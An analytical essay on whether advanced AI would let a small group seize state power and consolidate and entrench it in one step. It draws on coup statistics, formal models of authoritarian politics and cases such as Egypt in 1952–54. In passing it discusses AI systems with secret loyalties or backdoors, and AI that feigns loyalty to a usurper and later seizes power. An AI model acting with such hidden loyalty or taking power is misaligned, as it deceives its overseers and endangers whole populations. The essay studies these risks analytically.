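# Whether advanced AI would merge taking power, consolidating it and making it permanent

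## What the claim says and which three phases it would merge

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal takeover of a state by people who already hold some position inside it, most often senior military officers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. New rulers have usually needed months or years to secure the power they seized in hours, because they depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can withhold their obedience or give it to someone else.

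Some writers on AI think that this vulnerable period could disappear. If AI systems did the fighting, administration and production, a group that controlled those systems would not need anyone else's cooperation. The single-step claim is that taking power would then also secure it, and perhaps make it permanent. Davidson and his co-authors have in mind AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can also run robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers.

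### Seizure, consolidation, entrenchment

The everyday word "takeover" covers several things that have mostly happened at different times. Chile shows how far apart they can lie.

Seizure means the events by which a group takes control of a state's top offices and main armed forces. In Chile it took one day, 11 September 1973, when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende. His coalition had won 44 percent of the vote in congressional elections six months earlier, but that support did not help him. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the coup as an analogy for a sudden takeover by AI and notes that Allende could do little to stop the military from defecting.

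Consolidation is the period after a seizure of power in which the new rulers remove or win over those who could still unseat them. General Augusto Pinochet, the head of the Chilean army, began as one of four members of a junta, alongside the heads of the navy, the air force and the national police. He became president in 1974 but did not dismiss his main rival in the junta, the air force commander Gustavo Leigh, until 1978, nearly five years after the coup.

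Entrenchment means arrangements that keep rule in place for a very long time, through succession, shocks and changes of mind. Pinochet tried something like this with Chile's 1980 constitution, but it required him to hold a plebiscite in 1988. He lost, his fellow commanders would not help him override the result, and he left the presidency in 1990. North Korea comes closer to entrenchment, as rule there has passed from Kim Il Sung to his son and then his grandson.

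A counter-coup is an attempt from inside the state or the new ruling group to unseat people who have recently taken power by a coup. In Iraq, the Baath party and allied officers took power in February 1963. In November, Abdul Salam Arif, the officer they had made president, turned army units on the party and threw it out of government. The February coup still counts as a success in the statistics, because Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, political scientists who compiled a standard dataset of coups, require only that the plotters hold power for seven days. This low threshold matters when reading about a "successful coup" in the AI literature, because success in this sense means only seizing power.

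Some seizures of power are too gradual to date. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson distinguishes the military coup from the executive coup, or self-coup, in which a sitting head of state removes the checks on his own power one after another. His example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020, though no single day marks the change. Such cases complicate the single-step claim. A president who has spent ten years packing the courts and promoting loyal generals will look secure as soon as the last check falls, even without AI, because he has already consolidated his power. So if seizure and consolidation seem to coincide in a scenario, AI may have merged them, or the author may have dated the start of the process too late.

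### The argument and what it leaves out

The reasoning behind the claim is short enough to set out in full.

1. Rulers need a coalition (the people whose active support keeps them in power), because people do the work of ruling and can stop doing it.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI can do that work.
3. So a ruler who has such AI has nobody left to bargain with.
4. So a successful seizure already achieves consolidation and, since software does not grow old, entrenchment too.

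The opening premise has wide support, and political scientists have built a detailed theory on it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that military force needs personnel, government action needs civil servants, and economic output needs a broad workforce. Each of these groups holds a little power because it is needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very rapid AI progress might bring, observes that even dictators currently rely on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent popular uprisings.

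Most of the argument's problems are in the step from "AI can do the work" to "nobody is left to bargain with", which needs several further premises that are missing from the short version.

AI may be able to replace an army without having done so by the day of the seizure. The Forethought report says that advanced AI makes replacing human workers "technologically feasible", but that full automation will not happen overnight. A general who has designs for an excellent robot army but still commands an ordinary one has to worry about whether his colonels will stay loyal.

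Another is about obedience. The AI systems have to follow the new rulers in particular, and go on following them when somebody else gives contrary orders. Davidson and his co-authors describe two ways to get there. An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly puts one person's or one small group's orders above law and office. It has secret loyalty if it appears to serve an institution while serving someone else. They expect neither by default, and they foresee pressure on developers to build systems that respect the law. Some developers already aim at refusal. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models instructs them to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic itself. (An instruction in a document is one thing and a model's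 conduct under pressure is another, so this shows an intention and not yet a safeguard.)

Some people think the obedience premise fails so badly that the argument supports the opposite conclusion. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. It warns that autonomous AI agents may become impossible for the regime to align or punish, and may undermine it. It also expects automation to leave the regime with a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens. This second worry is weaker, because redundant citizens threaten a ruler only if they have something to withhold or some force to use, and the single-step claim disputes that they would. That objection doesn't apply to the worry about disobedient AI, but this worry is a conjecture about future systems, and the passage gives no estimate of how often or how soon they would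 turn on a government.

Another unstated premise, that everyone who could unseat a ruler is also someone he depends on, is false. A ruler's coalition consists of the people whose help he needs, but a foreign air force, or a company with its own advanced AI and the computers to run it, can remove him without ever having helped him. One commenter under the LessWrong posting of *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion thread on the Forethought report, makes the related concession that a coup would end the race to build better AI inside the country concerned, but not necessarily the race between countries. In the Alignment Forum copy of the thread, the reply is that a country with a big lead could probably end the international race soon afterwards as well. The commenter then grants that this argument does not work if the race is tight. Even if the reply is right, there would be a delay between the coup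 and the end of the international race. Its length would depend on the lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now.

The last gap is between secure rule and permanent rule. A ruler whom nobody can remove may still die, quarrel with his heirs, or decide on reflection to hold elections. For his rule to be permanent, something must keep his original wishes in force through such events, and the absence of a coalition is not enough by itself.

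### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that AI would "collapse" the phases can mean different things. Three versions of the claim are worth separating, because evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

In the mildest version of the claim, AI only speeds up consolidation. New rulers still have to deal with people who could unseat them, but this takes, say, weeks instead of years. Surveillance systems identify plotters early, and capable substitutes can immediately replace officials who resign in protest. The most direct evidence against this version would be a state with a heavily automated army and civil service whose new rulers took as long as usual to become secure. One such case would not settle the matter, since the claim is about typical durations. No cases exist yet, because nobody has seized a state whose army consisted of machines. Readers can test a written scenario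 by asking which of the rulers' tasks AI speeds up and whether the slowest task is among them.

Then there is consolidation without bargaining. Here the rulers may need plenty of time, but they spend it building and installing things, and at no point do they have to offer anybody a deal. This version is easier to refute. It takes one group of people whose cooperation the rulers must buy after the seizure: the technicians who keep the data centres running, a garrison commander who wants a ministry, a foreign supplier of chips who wants a concession. It is also logically independent of speed. If the rulers had to manufacture a million robots before they could do without the police, their consolidation might involve no bargaining whatever and still last longer than Pinochet's. (They would have to keep the police content in the meantime, of course, which is bargaining again. The version holds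 only if the rulers start with enough loyal machines to get through the building period.)

The strongest version, the single-step claim proper, says that consolidation disappears and that entrenchment comes with the seizure. These two parts can fail separately. The first is false if there is any interval after the seizure in which somebody could still unseat the rulers, whether by counter-coup, by an attack from abroad or through a rival's AI. Even an attempt that narrowly failed would show that the interval existed. The second is false if the rulers become secure but their rule later ends or changes course. No number of stable years can confirm the second part, because the regime could still collapse later, so support for permanence has to come from an account of the mechanism that would produce it.

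Continued repression may be a sign that rulers have not finished consolidating their power. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile that Hadshar wrote for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that autocrats repress their people partly to shore up their own position, so leaders whose power was guaranteed forever would lose their rational motive for jailing dissidents or restricting speech. By that reasoning, a regime still hunting opponents a year after seizing power probably has something left to fear. The sign is weak because, as Hadshar notes, spite and fanaticism can drive repression too.

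### Who says what

Readers often encounter the single-step claim second-hand, in a stronger form than in its sources. None of the main texts asserts the strongest version outright.

The Forethought summary comes closest to the argument above where Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that even dictators rely on others, and that advanced AI "removes this constraint". They add that strikes and civil disobedience might become ineffective once AI workers are available, and that rulers could replace even loyal coup supporters, which would give them a more stable grip on power than any before. Taken alone, this passage seems to describe rulers consolidating power without having to bargain.

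The introduction to the same report, however, puts the events in sequence. A coup leader may have human supporters at first, but automation could "subsequently" let him act entirely as he likes by replacing all humans, including his closest allies. Rulers have long consolidated power by removing the allies who helped them take it, as Pinochet did with Leigh. Automation would make this much easier, but it would still happen after the seizure, and the allies would have strong reason to act first while it was under way. Permanence is a further and more tentative point in the report, which states that coup leaders "could potentially" stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals. The report also describes a coup that may succeed only for a while, because the AI systems merely pretend to share the usurper's aims and later take power for themselves.

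How close a seizure comes to a single step also depends on which of the routes in the Forethought report it takes. If every military robot in the country were already loyal only to the head of state, he would have little left to secure at home. But a much smaller force might be enough to take power. The report notes that a few battalions have historically sufficed where they could keep the remaining forces from intervening. Davidson applies the same logic to AI in the AXRP interview, saying it would be enough if a tenth of the AI systems were secretly loyal and the other nine tenths defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. This is a persuasive argument that seizing power could become easy, but it counts against a single step, because a smaller seizing force leaves a larger inactive one that someone else could find a way to command. The report also describes coups that use AI only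 for advice, hacking or propaganda. These leave every human soldier and official in post, so the new rulers would still have to secure their cooperation, though with better advice.

Davidson is milder in conversation than the summary's wording suggests. His example of a failed consolidation is Ghana, where officers took power, met widespread dissatisfaction, and ended up handing the country back to a more democratic government, because a functioning country needed the rest of society to cooperate. He says powerful AI will "somewhat change that dynamic", since rulers may be able to replace the people who refuse. When Filan asks how a president with a loyal robot army would proceed, Davidson describes a gradual process. The president ignores one check after another, clears protesters off the street when he must, and replaces people who disobey him with AI. He would avoid showing more force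 than necessary, because it would help him if people continued to see his leadership as legitimate. Davidson is bolder about duration. He expects a group that has seized control in this way to keep it, and he finds it easy to tell a story in which this lasts a very long time.

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours contains the clearest statement against a single step, but it concerns the path from controlling one state to controlling the whole world. She agrees that a small group might seize a government without any human assistance. However, she writes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so there might be "a long path" between a successful power grab over one institution and control over everything that happens in the future. A grab could be an incremental step on that path, or the final step if power had already become very concentrated. This doesn't imply that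 rulers would be insecure at home in the meantime, so her argument is compatible with a single step within one country.

The long path does matter for permanence. Hadshar gives three reasons why extremely concentrated power would be hard to reverse: people without valuable labour or military force could not strike or revolt effectively, an AI-run government could preserve a dictator's values after his death, and a single global hegemon would face no external threats. The third reason applies only to a group that has already completed the long path, since a junta with complete control of one country could still be threatened by its neighbours.

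*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into schools. One of these, the dominance doctrine, holds that the first actor to build artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field) will gain overwhelming power over all others. The paper itself questions whether a state that wins the AI race could stay stable internally, because superintelligence makes "snap coups" possible, in which whoever controls the system could subvert any existing political or military authority. It adds that any group in control of a superintelligence would be insulated from political checks and balances.

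Of the three texts, this one comes closest to the strongest version, since insulation from all checks is more or less what consolidation achieves. But the word "snap" describes the speed of the seizure, and Amadori and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that a hacker or an engineer inserts into the AI system. It is hard to see why that would work only once. If one engineer can capture the state by capturing its AI, the new ruler has to fear that another engineer will do the same, and he will want to inspect his systems and staff carefully before he feels safe. That inspection would be a consolidation period, perhaps a brief one. Permanence takes a separate act in the dominance doctrine, because the winner cements its position only after it has stopped all other AI programmes by threat or by force.

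### The tests in order

A reader can test the claim's unstated premises one at a time. The first test below is whether the people inside the state still hold their posts. If they do, the strongest version of the claim fails, and the later tests help estimate how long the rulers remain vulnerable. Permanence comes last because the question arises only for rulers who have become secure.

1. Who could still unseat the new rulers on the morning after, and what do the rulers need from them?
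2. Have AI systems already replaced the soldiers, officials and workers, or could they do so only later?
3. Who can command, alter or switch off the AI systems, and do the systems obey?
4. How likely is a counter-coup in the first months?
5. Does any rival AI holder outside the group have systems near the frontier and the computers to run them?
6. Can foreign states intervene before the rulers are secure?
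7. How long do factories, chips and electricity delay the rulers' control on the ground?
8. Would secure rule survive death, succession, shocks and changes of mind?

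## What new rulers must do after taking power

A new ruler's own colleagues are usually the people best placed to unseat him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik classified how 303 authoritarian leaders lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through a constitutional procedure. Insiders from the leader's circle, government or security forces removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The count also excludes leaders who kept power, so it doesn't give the odds that a particular ruler will fall. The statistics on counter-coups in a later section come closer to that.

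Political scientists and economists have four main explanations for why he doesn't dismiss them all on the first day. All four can be true at once, but AI would have to change something different for each to stop applying.

### The price of loyalty

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate, of size S, is everyone who has some say in who leads. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The leader keeps these people loyal by giving them a little more than they could expect from a challenger.

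Suppose the state has 100 million to hand out, and the leader needs 100 supporters (W) from a selectorate of 10,000 (S). A challenger can offer to split everything among his own 100 supporters, which comes to a million each. But someone who defects to him can't be sure of a place among those 100 once he has won. If the challenger chooses at random from the selectorate, the defector's chance is W/S, or one in a hundred, so defecting is worth only 10,000 on average. The incumbent can keep all 100 supporters for slightly over one million in total, leaving him almost 99 million. If the selectorate shrinks to 200, the defector's chance rises to one half, and the leader must pay each supporter about 500,000, or 50 million in total. In this simple version, which leaves out spending that benefits everybody, the leader must give up a share W/S of his revenue, and loyalty weakens as W/S rises.

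Stalin could keep his subordinates' support by giving them relatively little, because they knew he could replace them with almost anyone. The tsars had fewer candidates to choose from, since they drew their senior officials from the aristocracy.

A new ruler is worse off than the formula suggests, because he doesn't yet know which of his supporters he can trust. In a later version of the theory, by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and Justin Melnick, leaders learn this gradually, and the risk of a coup falls the longer they stay in office. Consolidating power is partly a matter of sorting reliable supporters from unreliable ones. Rulers may also have to give supporters more to keep them loyal than W/S suggests. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of a small coalition often have power of their own, based on seniority or competence, and would keep it if the ruler fell. Among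 10,000 candidates for the next ruler's coalition, a general with his own division would have a better than average chance of getting in.

In these terms, automation lowers W. If W reaches zero, the ruler owes nothing to anyone, which restates the single-step claim. Even before automation replaces anyone, it might let the ruler keep officials loyal with smaller rewards, since an official who knows that software could do his job tomorrow is as easy to replace as Stalin's subordinates were. But an official who expects the ruler to replace him anyway gains nothing by staying loyal and would do best to rebel immediately.

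### Promises that supporters can enforce

The economist Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, asks why anyone should believe that a leader will pay what he promised. A leader needs "captains" to win a battle for power, but he can reward them only afterwards, when he needs them less.

In Myerson's model, a ruler collects revenue R and faces challengers who arrive at random. A leader with n captains beats a rival with m captains with probability n^s / (n^s + m^s), where s measures how much numbers matter. Fighting costs each captain c. In one example, R = 90, c = 5, s = 1.5, the discount rate is 5 percent and, if the unit of time is a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average. When both sides have 30 captains, each wins half the time, and a captain will fight only for an income of at least 2.5. Paying all 30 captains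 takes 75 of the 90 in revenue and leaves the leader 15.

If he keeps paying his supporters as promised, ruling is worth 15 / (0.05 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 100 to him, allowing for discounting and for the battles he may lose. If he stops paying everyone once he is in the palace, he enjoys the full 90 until the next challenger arrives and finds him undefended, which is worth 90 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 360. The captains can work out that he would cheat, so nobody fights for him in the first place.

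Myerson's solution is what he calls a strong court, where the captains meet, learn how the leader has treated each of them, and can bring him down at once if he cheats one. Cheating is then worth nothing to the leader while honest rule is still worth 100, so his promise becomes credible. In the same example, a leader whose captains never share information can't raise any force once his rivals bring more than about 12 captains. If the captains meet but can only refuse to fight for him next time, the limit is about 16.

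The colleagues who threaten a coup leader in his first months can do so because he had to give them that power to get them to join. This is a problem for the single-step claim, at least where the seizure needs human accomplices. A plotter who intends to replace his accomplices with machines has nothing credible to offer them. If they foresee the replacement, his plot should fail at the recruiting stage, so he has to deceive them or do without them.

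Leaders do sometimes deceive their supporters. Myerson acknowledges that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin tyrannised their own courtiers, but treats these as exceptions in which early supporters had misjudged the ruler. He adds that an established tyrant can spread enough suspicion to stop people from coordinating against him. Accomplices who have never seen an automated state might easily misjudge a leader, so the difficulty of recruiting them makes a plot harder but does not rule it out.

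Myerson also explains how a ruler can govern without his captains between challenges. Imagine two peasants who reach the same ripe field. If one claims the harvest and the other gives way, the claimant gains, but if both claim it, they fight and both lose. If everyone recognises the same ruler, he can settle the dispute without soldiers, because each peasant expects the other to follow his decision and would only hurt himself by fighting. A ruler therefore needs recognition as well as force. A junta that holds every barracks can still lack recognition if judges, banks and provincial officials are waiting to see who will be in charge next month. Machines could impose each decision by force instead, but this would take far more machines than ruling people who expect one another to comply.

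### How strong is strong enough

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin built a model that determines when a ruler can stop sharing power altogether, which neither theory does. They presented it in a 2006 working paper, *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, published in 2008 as "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies". *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) restates the model in a form that needs only addition.

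Every member of a ruling group has some strength, and any subgroup stronger than the rest combined can expel them. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their strength. Members can't make binding promises not to expel each other later, because no court exists to enforce them.

Give three rulers, A, B and C, strengths of 3, 4 and 5. None can act alone, because even C's 5 is less than the 7 that A and B have together. Any two of them can expel the third. The trouble comes after that:

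- If A and B expel C, B is then stronger than A and expels him.
- If A and C expel B, C expels A.
- If B and C expel A, C expels B.

In every pair the weaker partner would be the next to go, so he refuses to join. The three go on ruling together and divide the spoils 25, 33 and 42 percent. B would love to share with C alone, which would raise his portion to four ninths, but he can't trust C for a minute. The group holds together without affection, institutions or law, because each member can see who would come after him. (A working prediction of the 2006 paper is that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones, since a pair is stable only if the two are exactly equal.)

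If C's strength is raised to 10, he is stronger than the other two, who still have 7 between them. He expels both and rules alone, with no need for promises.

So in any scenario where rulers supposedly need nobody, one party must be stronger than all the others who can act put together. Being the strongest is not enough, since C was also the strongest in the first example. In this model the switch is abrupt. If A and B have strengths of 3 and 4, C must share power at a strength of 6.9 but can rule alone at 7.1.

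Real strength is hard to reduce to numbers like these. "Can act" includes anyone able to use force against the ruler, whether or not he depends on them, so a foreign army counts. A robot factory that will open next year adds no strength today, and neither does a garrison that will stay out of the crisis. A ruler who can keep his opponents from coordinating may not need to be stronger than all of them combined. Adding even one more strong party, such as a rival AI holder, can change who survives.

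The model also overstates the stronger side's chances, because it assumes that any advantage guarantees a win. Myerson's formula gives a rough idea of how large an advantage a cautious ruler might want. With s = 1.5, a ruler with a strength of 10 beats united opponents with a combined strength of 7 only about 63 percent of the time. To win 95 percent of the time, C would need a strength of about 50, roughly seven times that of his combined opponents. The exact ratio depends on s, and Myerson was counting captains, but a ruler who barely passes the test still has good reason to keep his partners happy.

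### From shared rule to sole rule

Svolik describes how a ruler usually gets from a strength of 5 to 10. A dictator rarely controls enough resources to govern alone when he takes office, so he rules with allies. His position gives him chances to enlarge his own power at their expense, and only their threat to remove him deters him. But the allies can't fully see what he is doing, and a rebellion may fail. If he puts a friend in charge of the capital's garrison, they have to decide whether this is worth risking their lives over, and often they do nothing. If several such moves succeed, the allies eventually become unable to stop him.

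*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, an earlier article by Svolik, distinguishes contested dictatorships, where the allies can still credibly threaten the dictator, from established ones, where they no longer can. Svolik thinks this change from contested to established should be rare, but regular enough to explain why personal autocrats emerge in all sorts of regimes. Established autocrats tend to lose power for reasons unconnected with their inner circle. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and a stroke ended Stalin's rule.

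The single-step claim is that AI would let a usurper begin with the power of an established autocrat, skipping the stage in which that power is contested. The three examples also show that escaping the threat from allies doesn't make a ruler's power permanent, because he can still lose it to an army, a crowd or a stroke.

Consolidation also need not end with one man on top. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that councils, parties and parliaments can make a dictatorship more stable. Svolik explains that this is partly because regular meetings under formal rules let the dictator's allies see whether he is keeping his bargain with them, so they don't rebel over a misunderstanding. Rulers at 3, 4 and 5 can last a long time this way.

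### Egypt, 1952 to 1954

On the night of 22 July 1952 the Free Officers, a secret group of mostly middle-ranking Egyptian officers, captured the army's headquarters in Cairo, and by morning they held the city. Their organiser, Lieutenant Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser, was 34 and unknown to the public, so they presented a popular general, Muhammad Naguib, as their leader. King Farouk abdicated on 26 July. By the seven-day standard in the coup statistics, the officers had succeeded by the end of July.

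They still had good reason to feel insecure. Britain had tens of thousands of troops in the Suez Canal Zone, within easy reach of Cairo. On the first morning, the officers sent word to the American embassy that foreigners were safe and that the coup was an internal affair, hoping the United States would restrain Britain. The British troops stayed in their bases. The officers also did not know how to run ministries, so they made an experienced civilian politician, Ali Maher, prime minister. When he resisted their plans for land reform, they replaced him with Naguib in September and within days limited landholdings to 200 feddans, about 84 hectares. This weakened the large landowners and gave many peasants a stake in the new regime. The regime treated workers more harshly. After a strike and riots at the Kafr el-Dawwar textile mills in August, a military court sentenced two men to hang.

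Over the winter the officers retired much of the high command, arrested a group of artillery officers accused of plotting a counter-coup, scrapped the constitution and dissolved the political parties. They spared the Muslim Brotherhood, a mass religious movement with friends among the officers, for another year. In June 1953 they abolished the monarchy. Naguib became president and Nasser became interior minister. Nasser's close friend Abdel Hakim Amer rose from major to major general and took command of the armed forces.

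By then the dangerous quarrel was inside the Revolutionary Command Council, the committee through which the leading officers ruled. Naguib wanted more authority for himself and an earlier return to parliamentary government. He resigned in February 1954, the council accepted, and Nasser became prime minister. But cavalry officers mutinied, crowds demonstrated for Naguib, and within days the council had to take him back as president.

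Nasser had the votes on the council but had misjudged who else could act, so he spent March gathering support among the officers and in the unions, while the council promised elections and its own dissolution. At the end of the month transport workers paralysed Cairo with a strike against the return of the old parties. (Khaled Mohieddin, a council member who had sided with Naguib, later wrote that Nasser had paid for the strike.) The council withdrew its promises. Nasser purged the cavalry and in April became prime minister again.

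In October Nasser signed an agreement under which British troops would leave the Canal Zone. A week later a member of the Muslim Brotherhood shot at him during a speech in Alexandria and missed. Nasser used the attack to crush the movement. In November, almost 28 months after the coup, he removed Naguib for good and put him under house arrest.

### The tasks, and why they interfere with one another

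Egypt's new rulers had five jobs to do, and in each of them somebody could have refused to cooperate.

| Task | What the officers did | Who could have refused |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the forces | Retired generals, arrested alleged plotters, purged the cavalry, gave Amer the command | Unit commanders and their troops |
| Staffing the state | Borrowed a civilian prime minister, then took ministries themselves | Politicians and civil servants |
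| Paying supporters | Handed out posts and promotions, redistributed land | Fellow officers, unions, peasants |
| Removing partners | Dismissed Maher, banned the parties, crushed the Brotherhood, ousted Naguib | The partners' followers in the army and the streets |
| Gaining recognition | Reassured Washington, declared a republic, reached terms with London | Foreign governments and the public |

The tasks interfere with one another, which is a large part of why consolidation takes time. Rewarding a partner strengthens someone the ruler may later have to remove. Using soldiers against strikers or crowds makes the ruler more dependent on soldiers; Gehlbach and colleagues cite models in which an army that carries out repression can demand concessions in return or overthrow the government. The ruler also has to choose between loyal people and able ones when filling posts. *The Political Economics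 of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of this research, argues that rulers often put loyalists in posts that require competence because doing so improves the regime's chances of survival. Amer was loyal, and he was still in command in June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a single morning.

A ruler with obedient and capable AI systems might escape some of these conflicts, because his officials could be both loyal and competent, and he would owe them nothing. He would still need recognition from other governments. London and Washington had to decide how to treat the officers in Cairo, regardless of who did the administrative work there.

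Nasser's path also fits the view that consolidation is a series of smaller seizures. Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, argues that dictators overcome strong elites by taking power piece by piece, with each move making a bolder one possible. In Egypt, the ban on parties left the Brotherhood without civilian allies, and Naguib had no armed allies after the cavalry was purged. Mahathir Mohamad did something similar over more than a decade in Malaysia, where the ruling party had well-established rules for checking its leaders. He got around the party through personal appointments, rule changes and new channels for making policy, and by the late 1990s he was strong enough to depose his deputy.

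To test the idea more widely, Cheung compiled data on 386 authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2004, sorted their methods into three main strategies, and estimated how likely a leader was to move from one to another. A leader's earlier strategy helped predict his next one, beyond what outside circumstances could explain. This supports the claim that the moves build on one another. It is weaker evidence that leaders plan the sequence, because a ruler who only took opportunities as they arose would also find later moves easier once his rivals were weaker.

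If Cheung is right, the coup is only the first of several gambles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler must make five further moves, that each has a 90 percent chance of success, and that any failure finishes him. His chance of getting through all five is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. Better intelligence and planning might raise the odds on each move to 99 percent, which would raise his overall chance to about 95 percent. Consolidation would then be much safer and probably quicker, but he would still have to make the five moves. The single-step claim is true only if no further moves are necessary. The example also overstates the danger of each move, because some rulers survive a failure. Nasser failed in his first attempt to remove Naguib but had the upper hand a month later.

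## Whether AI has replaced the soldiers, officials and workers

On 13 March 1920 a brigade of German troops marched into Berlin and made a right-wing politician, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. The elected government fled. Kapp met almost no armed resistance in the capital, but he gave up on 17 March, after civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers joined a general strike that stopped Berlin's trams and cut off its electricity.

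In the sense that matters here, AI has replaced someone if the ruler can still get the work done when that person stays at home. AI could have saved Kapp only if it had already been doing the work of the clerks, bankers and power-station crews that week. Software that might have taken over their jobs by the summer would have come too late, and software that only made them faster would not have helped, because they could still have refused to work.

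| Role | What the ruler needs | How people withhold it | AI has replaced them when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Guarding, patrolling, fighting challengers | Refusing orders, staying in barracks, changing sides | Machines can hold the key places, and supply and repair themselves, with every barracks empty |
| Officials | Taxes, orders, records, decisions, reports | Delay, leaks, lenient decisions, resignation | Systems decide cases and release money without a human signature |
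| Workers | Goods, services, revenue | Strikes, go-slows, tax evasion, emigration | Power, food, transport and revenue continue through a general strike |

### Soldiers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, argues that security forces restrain a government in two ways. First, a government can't antagonise these forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand by while others do. Second, units and individual soldiers can refuse particular orders.

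The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power this way in December 1989. His troops shot demonstrators in Timișoara and Bucharest for several days, but on 22 December the army sided with the demonstrators and he fled by helicopter.

To take this power away from soldiers, machines would have to load and repair the weapons, run the radio network, drive the fuel trucks and guard the television station, as well as shoot. If drones do the killing but soldiers arm them, the soldiers can still stop the killing by refusing to arm the drones.

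Soldiers also differ from clerks and machinists because they can still fight after they lose their jobs. In May 2003 the American-led occupation authority decided it could do without the Iraqi army and dissolved it. Many of the soldiers took their training and weapons into the insurgency. A ruler who automates his army must therefore disarm the old one or have machines strong enough to beat it.

Civilians with rifles are a smaller worry for the ruler. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, finds only weak evidence that an armed population keeps rulers in check. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but the rebels of 2011 needed NATO's air force to bring down Gaddafi. The review also cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. If that happens, people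 who no longer have a military role could become a military threat again.

### Officials, and what they tell the ruler

Officials who object to an order seldom need to refuse it outright. They can lose a file, ask for another legal opinion, warn the person they are supposed to arrest or send a document to a newspaper. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, people use their own judgement when they apply even a strict law. If somebody had successfully controlled them, AI officials would have no convictions of their own and no separate power base. The next section discusses that condition.

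The central bank had plenty of people who could pay out money, but they refused to do it on Kapp's authority. A system that only drafts payments would not have helped him, because officials would still have had to approve them. So when a scenario describes a government as automated, who holds the passwords and signing authority matters far more than how many documents AI writes.

A ruler also depends on officials to tell him what is happening in the country. On 21 December 1989, Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest, and it jeered him. He fled the next day. In what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma, repression makes people hide their discontent, so the ruler knows less about the threats to him and may be less secure.

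One argument in von Knebel is that AI would at least help with the knowledge problem. The Soviet Union could not process enough information to plan its economy well, but machine learning works better with all the data in one place, and a regime with no concern for privacy can put it there. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, reply that AI hides the knowledge problem without solving it, because the data are bad before any computer processes them. Local officials suppress reports of trouble when the central government demands stability, and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Citizens learn which words and movements attract attention and avoid them.

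Automated controls can give officials new ways to mislead or embarrass the central government. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly switched depositors' Covid health codes to red to stop them travelling to a protest.

The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested part of this argument. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) describes how he scored 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. The abstract of his study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that the AI became less accurate where censorship and repression were already heavier. Its accuracy dropped most in crises, when people say what they really think, and more data did not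 easily fix the problem. Crises are also when a ruler would rely on such a system most. Yang studied censorship of written posts, but a regime can also use cameras, informers and intercepted calls. A better language model might also recognise coded complaints that his missed, but it could not detect opinions that people never express.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that when real threats are rare, even an accurate system will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else. It will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then either ignore the alerts or pursue thousands of loyal citizens and make enemies of them.

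Their claim that no amount of processing power can change this is too strong. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, the same scan would flag only about ten innocent people. Capable AI might also investigate each of the 10,000 suspects thoroughly, which no secret police has enough staff to do.

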